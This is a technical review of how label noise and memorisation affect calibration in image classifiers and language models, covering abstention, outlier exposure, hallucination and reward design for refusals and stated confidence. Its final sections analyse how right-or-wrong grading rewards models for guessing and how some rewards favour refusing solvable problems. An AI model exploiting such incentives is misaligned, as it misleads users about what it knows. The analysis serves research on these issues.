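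Discounting also changes the network's confidence when it can't separate the outlier from other examples. If 56 cats, one of them mislabelled "dog", share the same logits, the discounting loss is lowest at 99.9998% "cat", compared with 98.2% under cross-entropy. The higher confidence is better here because all 56 are cats. But for a blurred photograph that nine of ten annotators called "cat", the loss is lowest at 99.93% instead of 90%. The loss discounts a minority label as if it were a mistake even when the picture is ambiguous, so it can cause overconfidence without any memorisation.

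Martinez and Stiefelhagen tested their loss on CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels replaced at random. It reached 61.1% accuracy, compared with 54.5% for cross-entropy. Without added noise, the two were almost equal. A stronger discount did slightly worse than cross-entropy when 80% of the labels were random. Accuracy with mean absolute error stayed at 1%, which is chance, even with the original labels. At the start of training, each of the 100 classes has a probability of about 1%, so the factor p shrinks every example's gradient to about a hundredth of its size. At that stage, a discounting loss can't distinguish wrong labels from labels that the network hasn't learned yet.

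Another approach builds known label-error rates into the training loss, similar to the correction for fitting a temperature on noisy held-out labels. Zhang and Sabuncu point out that this may not help a network that can memorise its training set. With two classes and 20% wrong labels, the corrected loss is −log(0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to the example's recorded label. This loss is still lowest at p = 1, so if the network can fit an example separately from the others, training still pushes it towards certainty in that label.

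*An Adaptive Version of the Boost by Majority Algorithm* (Freund, 2001) introduced BrownBoost, a boosting algorithm that can give hard examples little weight. The user sets a total running time c, and an example's weight is exp(−(m + s)²/c), where m is its score for the recorded label and s is the time left. The weight is small if the score is too negative to become positive in the time left. With c = 4 and no time left, an outlier with a score of −4 has a weight of 0.018, while an example on the boundary has a weight of 1. AdaBoost would give the outlier 55 times the weight of the boundary example. The drawback of BrownBoost is that the user has to estimate how noisy the labels are to choose c.

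### Paying to give no class

A network can also learn to abstain. Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, added one output to the softmax for giving no class. Their deep abstaining classifier has the loss

L = (1 − a)H + α log(1/(1 − a)),

where a is the probability of abstaining and α is its price. H is the cross-entropy over the ordinary classes, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. Abstaining reduces the first term but increases the second.

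For a given cross-entropy H, the loss is lowest when the probability of abstaining, a, is 1 − α/H if H is greater than the abstention penalty α, and 0 otherwise. The cat photograph has a cross-entropy of 3.07 under the label "dog" and 0.07 under "cat". If α is 1, the best probability of abstaining with the wrong label is 67%, which reduces the pull towards "dog" to about a third of its usual strength. With the right label, the best probability of abstaining is 0.

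A fixed penalty for abstaining doesn't work for long. Thulasidasan and colleagues proved that gradient descent on this loss never pushes the recorded label's logit down, so the network keeps learning labels while it abstains. If the penalty is very low, the network soon abstains on everything and stops learning. Otherwise, it eventually fits even the wrong labels well enough that abstaining no longer lowers the loss.

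The penalty for abstaining therefore changes during training. For the first 20 epochs the network can't abstain, and the program keeps a running average of its cross-entropy. The penalty starts at 1/64 of that average. If the average is 1.28, for example, the penalty starts at 0.02, and abstaining lowers the loss for every example whose label has a probability below 98%. The penalty then rises steadily, so the network abstains on fewer and fewer examples.

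In their main tests, wrong labels went with a visible feature of the picture. They used STL-10, which has 5,000 training photographs in ten classes, and they smudged 10% of these and gave the smudged ones random labels. The network learned to abstain on most smudged test pictures and on few others. When they showed it the same picture without the smudge, it predicted the class correctly. In another test they blurred 20% of the pictures and randomised the labels of the blurred training pictures. An ordinary network was 63% accurate, and the abstaining one was about 79% accurate on the pictures it classified. Much of that difference comes from abstaining on the blurred pictures. The ordinary network did no better than chance on those, so its accuracy on the sharp ones must have been about 76%.

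They also randomised the labels of all the monkey pictures in the training set. The abstaining network declined to classify about 80% of the monkeys in the test set. An ordinary network classified only about 20% of them correctly, yet many of its predictions had a confidence of 90% or more, and most of those were wrong. This is direct evidence that training on random labels can cause overconfidence on similar new inputs, although the noise here affected a whole class rather than isolated outliers.

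When label errors are random, no visible feature marks them. For these errors, Thulasidasan and colleagues used abstention to clean the data. They stopped training at the epoch with the best results on a clean validation set, removed the training examples that the network still misclassified, and trained an ordinary network on the rest. The table compares the accuracy of this method with the accuracy of removing exactly the corrupted labels.

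| Data set | Labels randomised | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | Cleaned by abstention | Perfectly cleaned | Examples removed by abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 88.9% | 89.8% | 92.9% | 92.6% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 79.7% | 82.5% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 74.8% | 86.4% | 75% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 69.2% | 66.8% | 73.6% | 77.2% | 18% |
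| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 57.2% | 69.5% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 32.2% | 58.5% | 87% |

Cleaning improved on cross-entropy in every row, but on CIFAR-100 it was far less effective than perfect cleaning. The comparison with generalised cross-entropy is less reliable because those figures come from Zhang and Sabuncu's own runs. Liu and colleagues quote 58.7% for cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, which is ten points below the figure here, and generalised cross-entropy looks much better against that lower baseline.

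The methods perform differently when errors follow a pattern. In the next comparison, 40% of the labels in the affected classes were changed to a single other class, such as "cat" to "dog". The error-rate correction used the true rates, which developers seldom know.

| Data set and noise | Generalised cross-entropy | Correction with known error rates | Cleaned by abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% random | 87.1% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
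| CIFAR-10, 40% patterned | 76.7% | 88.1% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% random | 61.8% | 54.7% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% patterned | 47.2% | 70.8% | 65.3% |

A discounting loss relies on the network giving wrong labels a low probability. If 40% of cats have the label "dog", the network learns that "dog" is a likely label for a cat, and the loss hardly discounts those examples. The correction with known error rates does better here because the errors follow a pattern that the network learns.

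Abstention doesn't permanently prevent memorisation either. In the smudge test, the network abstained on about the right share of training pictures between epochs 120 and 150, but it began to fit the random labels after the learning rate was cut at epoch 160. Developers therefore need a clean validation set to decide when to stop training. Thulasidasan and colleagues measured accuracy and how often the network abstained, but not calibration.

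### Training on inputs outside all classes

A deep abstaining classifier learns to decline to classify examples whose labels it can't predict. Developers can instead collect inputs that belong to none of the classes and train the network to be uncertain about them. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) added a loss on such inputs equal to the cross-entropy between a uniform target and the network's output. With K classes, the gradient of this loss with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − 1/K, where p_k is the probability the network gives that class. If a network trained to classify cats, dogs and foxes gives a teapot a 94% probability of being a dog, the added loss pushes the dog logit down and the other two up until all three are equal.

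For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Hendrycks and colleagues took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures, after removing the CIFAR pictures from it. They fine-tuned a trained network with outlier exposure for ten epochs, then tested it on other unfamiliar inputs, such as textures and house numbers. At a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar inputs, the share of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. Classification error rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%, and it fell to 4.26% when they used outlier exposure from the start of training.

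They also measured calibration on a mixture of ordinary and unfamiliar inputs, counting every prediction on an unfamiliar input as wrong. Both networks used temperature scaling. The root-mean-square error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more.

| Data set | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, with outlier exposure | Root-mean-square error, temperature scaling | Root-mean-square error, with outlier exposure |
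|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.109 | 0.024 | 0.223 | 0.048 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.126 | 0.056 | 0.194 | 0.093 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.113 | 0.065 | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.120 | 0.069 |

Outlier exposure cut the calibration error by roughly half or more on every data set, but the exact figures are less certain. Hendrycks and colleagues report that half of the inputs in the calibration test were unfamiliar. A softmax over ten classes always has a confidence of at least 10%, so the unfamiliar half alone should add about 0.05 to the ECE on SVHN, twice the reported total. Their detection tests used one unfamiliar input for every five ordinary ones, and the calibration test may have used the same ratio.

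These measurements don't show how confidence changes on ordinary inputs alone. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *OpenMix* that outlier exposure made a Wide ResNet underconfident in its correct predictions on CIFAR-10. It also made the network's mistakes harder to detect. With a threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions, the share of wrong predictions accepted rose from 30.2% to 38.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.6% to 63.0% on CIFAR-100. They compare this to the effect of label smoothing. Outlier exposure packs the features of each class more tightly, which leaves less difference between easy and hard examples.

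The OpenMix method gives unfamiliar inputs a separate class and blends them with ordinary training pictures. A blend of 70% cat picture and 30% unfamiliar picture has a target of 70% "cat" and 30% "none of the classes". The extra class alone helped little, but with blending the network became better at ranking its mistakes below its correct predictions.

Outlier exposure works only with inputs that someone has already identified as belonging to no class. If the training set contains a teapot labelled "dog", the ordinary loss still pushes the network towards "dog", although other teapots in the outlier collection push it towards an uncertain prediction. The collection can also contain examples that belong to a class. Removing the exact CIFAR pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images may have left other pictures of cats in it, and the added loss would then train the network to make uncertain predictions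 for them.

### Finding mislabelled examples

Before developers can drop mislabelled examples, they have to find them. Most automatic methods train a model and give each recorded label a trust score. Chibane and colleagues compared four of these:

- CleanLab averages the probability of the recorded label over models that did not train on that example.
- Consensus takes the share of such models that predict the recorded label.
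- Area under the margin averages the example's margin over the whole of training, which is low if the network fits the label late.
- Small loss uses the training loss of one finished model.

Small loss is a poor sign that a label is correct when a network interpolates its training data, because the loss on a memorised error is also close to zero. Held-out models avoid this problem. Their consensus score estimates the second term in Feldman's memorisation score, which is the chance of predicting the label without having trained on the example.

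Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published confident learning in 2021, and its software is also called CleanLab. Confident learning sets a separate threshold for each class, equal to the average held-out probability of that class among examples labelled with it. Suppose the average is 95% for "cat" and 60% for "fox". A picture labelled "fox" then counts as a likely cat if its cat probability is at least 95%, while a picture labelled "cat" needs only a 60% fox probability to count as a likely fox. The lower threshold allows for the model's weaker confidence in foxes. Counting these disagreements gives an estimate of how often each class receives each wrong label.

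Chibane and colleagues tested whether calibrating the model first gives better trust scores. They used two methods that fit an increasing curve from the model's confidence to its observed accuracy. They then removed the examples with the lowest scores, trained a linear classifier on the rest and measured its test loss. On 19 text and table data sets, calibration significantly lowered this loss for all four detectors. It began to help with a few dozen calibration examples, and the benefit levelled off at a few hundred. When the calibration set contained wrong labels, the loss was about the same as without calibration.

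Calibration mainly changed which examples the detectors removed. Uncalibrated detectors removed examples of rare classes at a higher rate than others, and calibration made the two rates about equal. In a collection of text messages that was 90% legitimate, the five messages that the uncalibrated detector ranked most suspicious were all labelled "spam", three of them correctly. After calibration, the top five included two spam messages that keyword rules had labelled legitimate.

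Calibration has a more limited effect on rare examples within a class. Fifteen of the 19 data sets have only two classes. With two classes, such as cats and dogs, an increasing calibration curve can change how suspicious the examples labelled "cat" look compared with those labelled "dog", but it can't change how a single model ranks the examples labelled "cat". If the model gives both a hairless cat and a dog mislabelled "cat" a 20% probability of being a cat, they still have equal trust scores after calibration.

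### Pruning during training

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning* (2022), Patra, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues removed examples during training to improve calibration. They kept a moving average of the network's confidence in each example. At regular intervals, they removed the same percentage of examples from every class, starting with those with the lowest averages.

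This score does not depend on the recorded label. If the network is 94% confident that a cat labelled "dog" is a cat, the example scores high and stays in the training set. The procedure therefore removes low-confidence examples, which are more likely to be ambiguous or atypical than plainly mislabelled.

Patra and colleagues combined pruning with focal loss and a term that penalises the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each training batch. The table compares the full method with focal loss alone, both using a ResNet-50.

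| Data set | ECE, focal loss | ECE, full method | Test error, focal loss | Test error, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.034 | 0.006 | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.033 | 0.017 | 26.6% | 26.6% |
| SVHN | 0.126 | 0.004 | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Mendeley V2 (medical images) | 0.126 | 0.117 | 31.4% | 22.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.044 | 0.014 | 46.8% | 51.3% |

ECE fell on all five data sets, but pruning may not be responsible, because the batch penalty targets miscalibration directly. Patra and colleagues report the training time of focal loss with that penalty and no pruning, but not its ECE. On CIFAR-10, giving the penalty more weight also increased the number of predictions above 95% confidence, a benefit they attribute to pruning. A rival method that combines focal loss with a different calibration penalty had an ECE of 0.011 on CIFAR-10 without pruning, and on the smaller ResNet-32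 it was slightly better calibrated than the full method.

The best evidence for pruning is a test that varied only the pruning interval. On CIFAR-10, ECE was lowest with pruning every five epochs, the shortest interval discussed, while test error fell steadily as the interval grew. This suggests that pruning improved calibration but somewhat reduced accuracy, though the test had no run without pruning. The clearest benefit is speed, since training took 20% to 40% less time than with focal loss.

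Pruning could also make the batch penalty less reliable. Suppose a network is 98% accurate on the easiest 90% of examples and 50% accurate on the rest, or 93.2% accurate overall. If pruning removes the hard examples, the penalty pushes average confidence towards 98%. New data still contain hard examples, so the network would be overconfident by about five points.

### The cost to rare groups

A rare example can look as suspicious as a mislabelled one. Only about half of the labels that Northcutt and colleagues' models flagged were wrong, so a method that discounts or drops every suspect example will do the same to many correctly labelled ones. This can reduce accuracy, as it did when Feldman and Zhang removed memorised examples.

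The abstaining classifier can discard many correctly labelled examples. On CIFAR-100 with 60% of the labels randomised, it removed 77% of the training set. The removed examples therefore included at least 17% of the training set that was correctly labelled, which is more than two fifths of all the correct examples. These may not all have been rare, but a network that at first abstains on all but the easiest examples is likely to start classifying the rare ones last.

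Whether dropping suspect examples reduces error depends on how many of them are mislabelled and how much each one affects new predictions. Suppose a training set of 10,000 pictures has 200 wrong labels and 300 rare but correct examples, and all 500 look equally suspicious. If each rare example is the only one from a group that makes up one in 10,000 new inputs, dropping the rare examples can raise the error rate by up to three percentage points. If each memorised wrong label also causes one wrong prediction in 10,000, dropping the mislabelled examples lowers the error rate by only two points. The reduction would be smaller still if the network fitted each wrong label so narrowly that it affected few other inputs.

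Early-learning regularisation and the forgetting procedure in *Unleashing Mask* can also make the model fit rare examples less well. Memorisation-aware training favours these examples but risks fitting more wrong labels.

Removing equal shares from every class, as Patra and colleagues do, protects rare classes but not rare groups within a class. It can remove every hairless cat and still leave the intended number of cats. The network would then have to classify new hairless cats by their resemblance to other animals. If it classified 20% of them correctly with 80% average confidence, it would be overconfident by 60 percentage points on that group.

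Chibane and colleagues come closest to measuring this harm. They counted how many rare-class examples the detectors removed, and found that calibrating first improved balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. But they didn't measure the final classifier's calibration by group. Patra and colleagues report ECE for the whole test set and for predictions above 95% confidence, and Hendrycks and colleagues report it for a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured calibration separately for atypical inputs and for groups of skin tones, but they were evaluating corrections made after training.

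A low overall ECE doesn't rule out severe overconfidence in a rare group. Patra and colleagues report an ECE of 0.006 on CIFAR-10, which would be possible even if the model were overconfident by 60 percentage points on a group making up 1% of the pictures.

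## Language models trained to answer what they cannot know

Most image classifiers have to name a class even for a photograph that fits none of their classes, but a language model can write "I don't know", because that is text like any other. Training can still require an answer that the model has no basis for. For example, if a little-known person's birthday appears on only one web page and nothing else in the training data helps to predict the date, the model can only memorise it.

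### What carries over from classifiers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. Developers train it with cross-entropy on the actual next token, so the gradient is again the predicted probability minus the target. Each text supplies only one target per step, even where many other continuations would be acceptable.

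Unlike an image classifier, a language model has two kinds of confidence, which are the probability it gives to an answer and how certain its wording sounds. It can give "3 March" a probability of 1% and still write "She was born on 3 March" without hedging.

Language models also usually make only a few passes over each text in the huge collection used for pretraining, while many of the image networks that memorised their outliers made hundreds of passes. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of examples, which developers may repeat many times.

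### Facts that appear only once

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining leads to hallucinations even if every training text is true. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

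The argument builds on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose 200 of 1,000 statements about birthdays concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the data. About 20% of further statements from the same source would then concern people the data don't cover. A model that imitates the source also writes about such people and has to guess their birthdays, so it makes errors even if it has memorised every fact it saw once. Feldman used examples seen only once to show why memorising helps, whereas here their number is used to estimate how much the model has never seen.

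With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays) and N is the number of training examples. With s = 20% and δ = 0, the bound is 18% for 100 million examples but only 8% for one million.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability that the model and the source give to the answers the model rates above 1/m. Cross-entropy training tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by scaling those probabilities up or down. A small δ is a much weaker condition than an ECE of zero. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything outside a fixed list of facts can avoid errors without violating the bound, because its δ is large.

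A pretrained model can therefore hallucinate without being overconfident. If it gives each of 365 dates the same probability, it is well calibrated, yet almost any date it writes will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

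The reference answers in fine-tuning data often contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested how learning such facts affects the ones the model already knew. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and short questions about people, places and organisations. The pretrained model answered each question 170 times, with different sample questions in the prompt, and they classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

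The model fitted unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. With half the training set unknown, test accuracy was 43.0% when training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes. By then the model had fitted most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had fitted all of them, and accuracy had fallen to 38.8%. Removing the unknown facts made almost no difference to accuracy at the early stopping point but prevented most of the later decline.

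A simple regression summarises the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U (in percent),

where K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has fitted, each divided by the size of the training set. For a set that is half unknown, fitting all the unknown examples should cost 4.15 percentage points, close to the measured 4.2. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that did not occur in fine-tuning. The largest drop came from training only on unknown facts. On test questions that the pretrained model had consistently answered correctly, accuracy was 95.6% after early stopping but 55.8% after full fitting.

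Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". They report the share of test questions that the model answered and its accuracy on those, which give the following shares of all test questions:

| Label on unknown facts | Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| True answer | Fully fitted | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
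| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | Fully fitted | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The new labels cut wrong answers by more than half but removed a smaller number of correct ones. They also prevented most of the damage from long training. The study measured accuracy, not the probabilities behind the answers, so it shows an increase in false statements but not how confident the model was in them.

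### A habit of answering, or interference between facts?

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a habit of giving answers it has no grounds for. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same decline in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models but attributed it mainly to a different cause. In their smallest model, accuracy on known facts held out from training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 95.8%.

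To find the cause, they taught the model invented facts about two kinds of name. Some resembled real names, such as "Bergadena", a fictional city in Greece, and others were random identifiers. The realistic names made the model forget facts about real places, such as Milan, and the forgetting increased with the number of new facts. The random identifiers caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. A habit of answering should have done similar damage in both cases, so the results point to interference, in which learning a new fact changes how the model represents similar old ones.

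This is strong evidence about forgetting, but Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model could answer the question before fine-tuning. A habit of answering might still matter for questions the model could never answer.

They also tested ways to prevent the forgetting. Training only the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, kept accuracy on held-out known facts at 93.1%, but the model learned only 1% of the new facts. Self-distillation worked better when the gowas to learn the new facts. It penalises the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself, much as early-learning regularisation holds an image network to its early predictions. With this penalty, accuracy on known facts fell only about two points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning.

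### What models do with unfamiliar questions

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied training questions that the model had little basis for answering. When a model can't connect these questions to their answers, it can still lower its loss by learning which answers usually go with unfamiliar questions. They proposed that the model then falls back on those answers as a blind guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

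One experiment used Llama 2 7B and MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options. When the correct options in training were spread evenly over A to D, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved towards 25% for each option. When the unfamiliar training questions had only B or C as their answer, the predictions moved towards 50% for each of those two.

When correct answers are spread evenly across four options, 25% is the right confidence for a guess. Training on unfamiliar questions therefore doesn't by itself make a model overconfident. The model behaves like an image network that can't isolate its outliers and so learns how often each label occurs. In the PaLM 2-S experiment, by contrast, 50 passes over the training data gave the model time to memorise each answer separately.

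In a second test, Kang and colleagues used trivia questions that the model had to answer in its own words. A model trained on the true answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with the label "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions, increasingly gave that reply instead. A third model was trained with just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were not matched to the unfamiliar questions, and how often it gave that reply did not depend on a question's familiarity. Developers therefore need to know which facts a model lacks to teach it when to decline.

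Long fine-tuning can also raise confidence when the answers are correct. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They compared the model after three and after ten passes:

| | After 3 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.6% | 76.4% |
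| Average accuracy on six less similar test sets | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| ECE | 0.145 | 0.204 |

After ten passes, most of the model's solutions had an average token probability, used as the measure of confidence, above 90%. Each problem came with one worked solution, and repeated training lowered the probabilities of other valid solutions. This shows that repetition can harm calibration without harming accuracy on familiar problems. It is only indirect evidence about answers that have no basis, because the training answers did have one. The calibration result also comes from a single pair of models.

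### The value of a guess

Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels reduces false answers, but it can lower a model's score on a test that counts only correct ones. If each correct answer is worth one point, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and abstaining earns zero. Guessing therefore gives a higher average score whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday with 365 possible dates.

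Now suppose that the test deducts c points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes p − c(1 − p), and abstaining still scores zero, so answering is better only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). Setting c to t/(1 − t) puts this threshold at a chosen confidence t. The table gives the expected score for answering; a negative number means abstaining is better.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (threshold 50%) | Penalty 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) |
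|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (random date) | +0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 25% | +0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −6.50 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues propose that existing tests adopt such penalties and state the threshold in each question's instructions. (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) This would test whether a model adjusts its behaviour to the threshold, without requiring it to report a probability. The penalty for abstaining in a deep abstaining classifier sets a similar threshold.

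Which of the fine-tuned PaLM models scores higher depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With early stopping and no penalty, the model that always answers scores 43 points per 100 questions, while the one that learned to say "I don't know" scores 36. With a penalty of one point per error, the scores are −14 and +14. The second model scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 0.19 points.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit. They conclude that hallucinations persist partly because developers optimise models for such tests. Their calculation shows that this grading creates an incentive to guess, but they did not change the grading and retrain a model, so how much the incentive affects real models is unknown.

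### Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning brings this kind of grading into training itself. The model writes several responses to a question, a program compares them with an answer key, and training makes rewarded responses more likely. To see the effect, treat each possible response as a class with logit z_k, probability p_k and reward R_k. The expected reward is J = Σ_k p_k R_k, and its derivative is

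∂J/∂z_k = p_k (R_k − J).

Training therefore makes a response more likely if its reward is above the current average, and less likely if it is below. Suppose a model answers a hard question like this:

| Response | Probability | Reward | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer in the key | 10% | 1 | +0.09 |
| A different answer | 40% | 0 | −0.04 |
| "I don't know" | 50% | 0 | −0.05 |

The model becomes less likely to abstain, even though its answer would usually have been wrong. The numbers are the same if the answer key is wrong, so training then reinforces a false answer.

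Rewarding a model for giving the keyed answer pushes it towards that answer with strength p(1 − p), where p is the answer's probability, while supervised fine-tuning would push with strength 1 − p. A wrong keyed answer that the model almost never produces therefore has almost no effect. Maximising this reward is the same as minimising generalised cross-entropy with q = 1, which discounts improbable labels. Plausible errors in the key are more dangerous because the model produces those answers more often.

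If a question has no answer and no response earns a reward, then J = 0 and training on that question doesn't change the model. The model can still learn to guess from answerable questions, where a refusal never earns more than the average response.

Kang and colleagues show that the reward for abstaining can change this behaviour. They gave Llama 2 7B a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among four options earned −1.75 on average. When abstaining also earned −3, the model increasingly guessed at random on unfamiliar questions, but when abstaining earned zero, it increasingly abstained.

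### Lost refusals

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how ordinary right-or-wrong rewards affect refusals. They trained four open models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with every prompt telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as problems with a necessary number missing. Refusal rates fell for all four models, including a drop from 30% to 8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of mathematics problems. The researchers had not added unanswerable problems to this training set, so the drop was mainly a side effect of training on ordinary problems.

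In another run, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. The table compares the two kinds of training.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable mathematics: standard → with 10% unanswerable | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
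| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |

Refusals rose sharply in the three larger models. The smallest model refused most unanswerable questions only once the share reached 30%. On five sets of solvable mathematics problems, accuracy mostly fell by zero to five points. The largest drops, of up to ten points, were on a set of only 40 problems.

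The scores of 94% and 99% on factual questions don't show whether the models can distinguish unanswerable factual questions from answerable ones. A model that refused every factual question would score 100% on that test, and all five tests of accuracy were in mathematics.

This reward also favors refusing some solvable problems. The model gets a point for refusing an unanswerable problem or for answering a solvable one correctly, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever the problem is more likely to be unanswerable than the model is to solve it. For example, a model that assigns a 10% chance to a problem being unanswerable and a 5% chance to solving it should refuse. The training labels were also imperfect. Another language model, o3-mini, wrote the unanswerable versions, and about 13% of a sample failed when Shi and colleagues checked it by hand. If some of these were still solvable,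 training rewarded the model for refusing problems it could have solved.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A reward can also take into account how sure the model claims to be. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and then a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = C − (q − C)²,

where C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the best confidence to state is p. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

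An answer with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 on average if the model states 10% confidence, but −0.8 if it states 100%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, so the model gains nothing by giving one. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right would have a negative expected reward even with the correct confidence, so a deliberately wrong answer would earn more.

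Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions whose answers require combining two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the prompts and both from another third, so the model had to answer many questions without the evidence it needed. The table shows results on the same task and on six others. The separate classifier is a second model they trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

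| Training | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, ECE improved on the training task but got worse on the others. In both cases it equals one minus the accuracy, as it would for a model that stated 100% confidence in every answer. If the pretrained model's ECE came entirely from overconfidence, its average stated confidence was already about 93%. The lower ECE on the training task therefore came from better accuracy, not from lower stated confidence.

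The new reward nearly removed the calibration error on the training task, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other tasks, the ECE was about half that of the pretrained model but still large, at 0.21. The model still answers every question, so someone has to decide what level of confidence is too low to act on.

This reward teaches the model to predict whether its answer will match the key, and a correct answer doesn't always match. On this task, Damani and colleagues accepted only exact matches, so a correct answer in different words counted as wrong. If that happens to one correct answer in ten, the model maximises its expected reward by stating 90% confidence, even when it is certain to be right. If the key itself is wrong and the model has memorised it, the model would earn the full reward by giving the false answer with 100% confidence.
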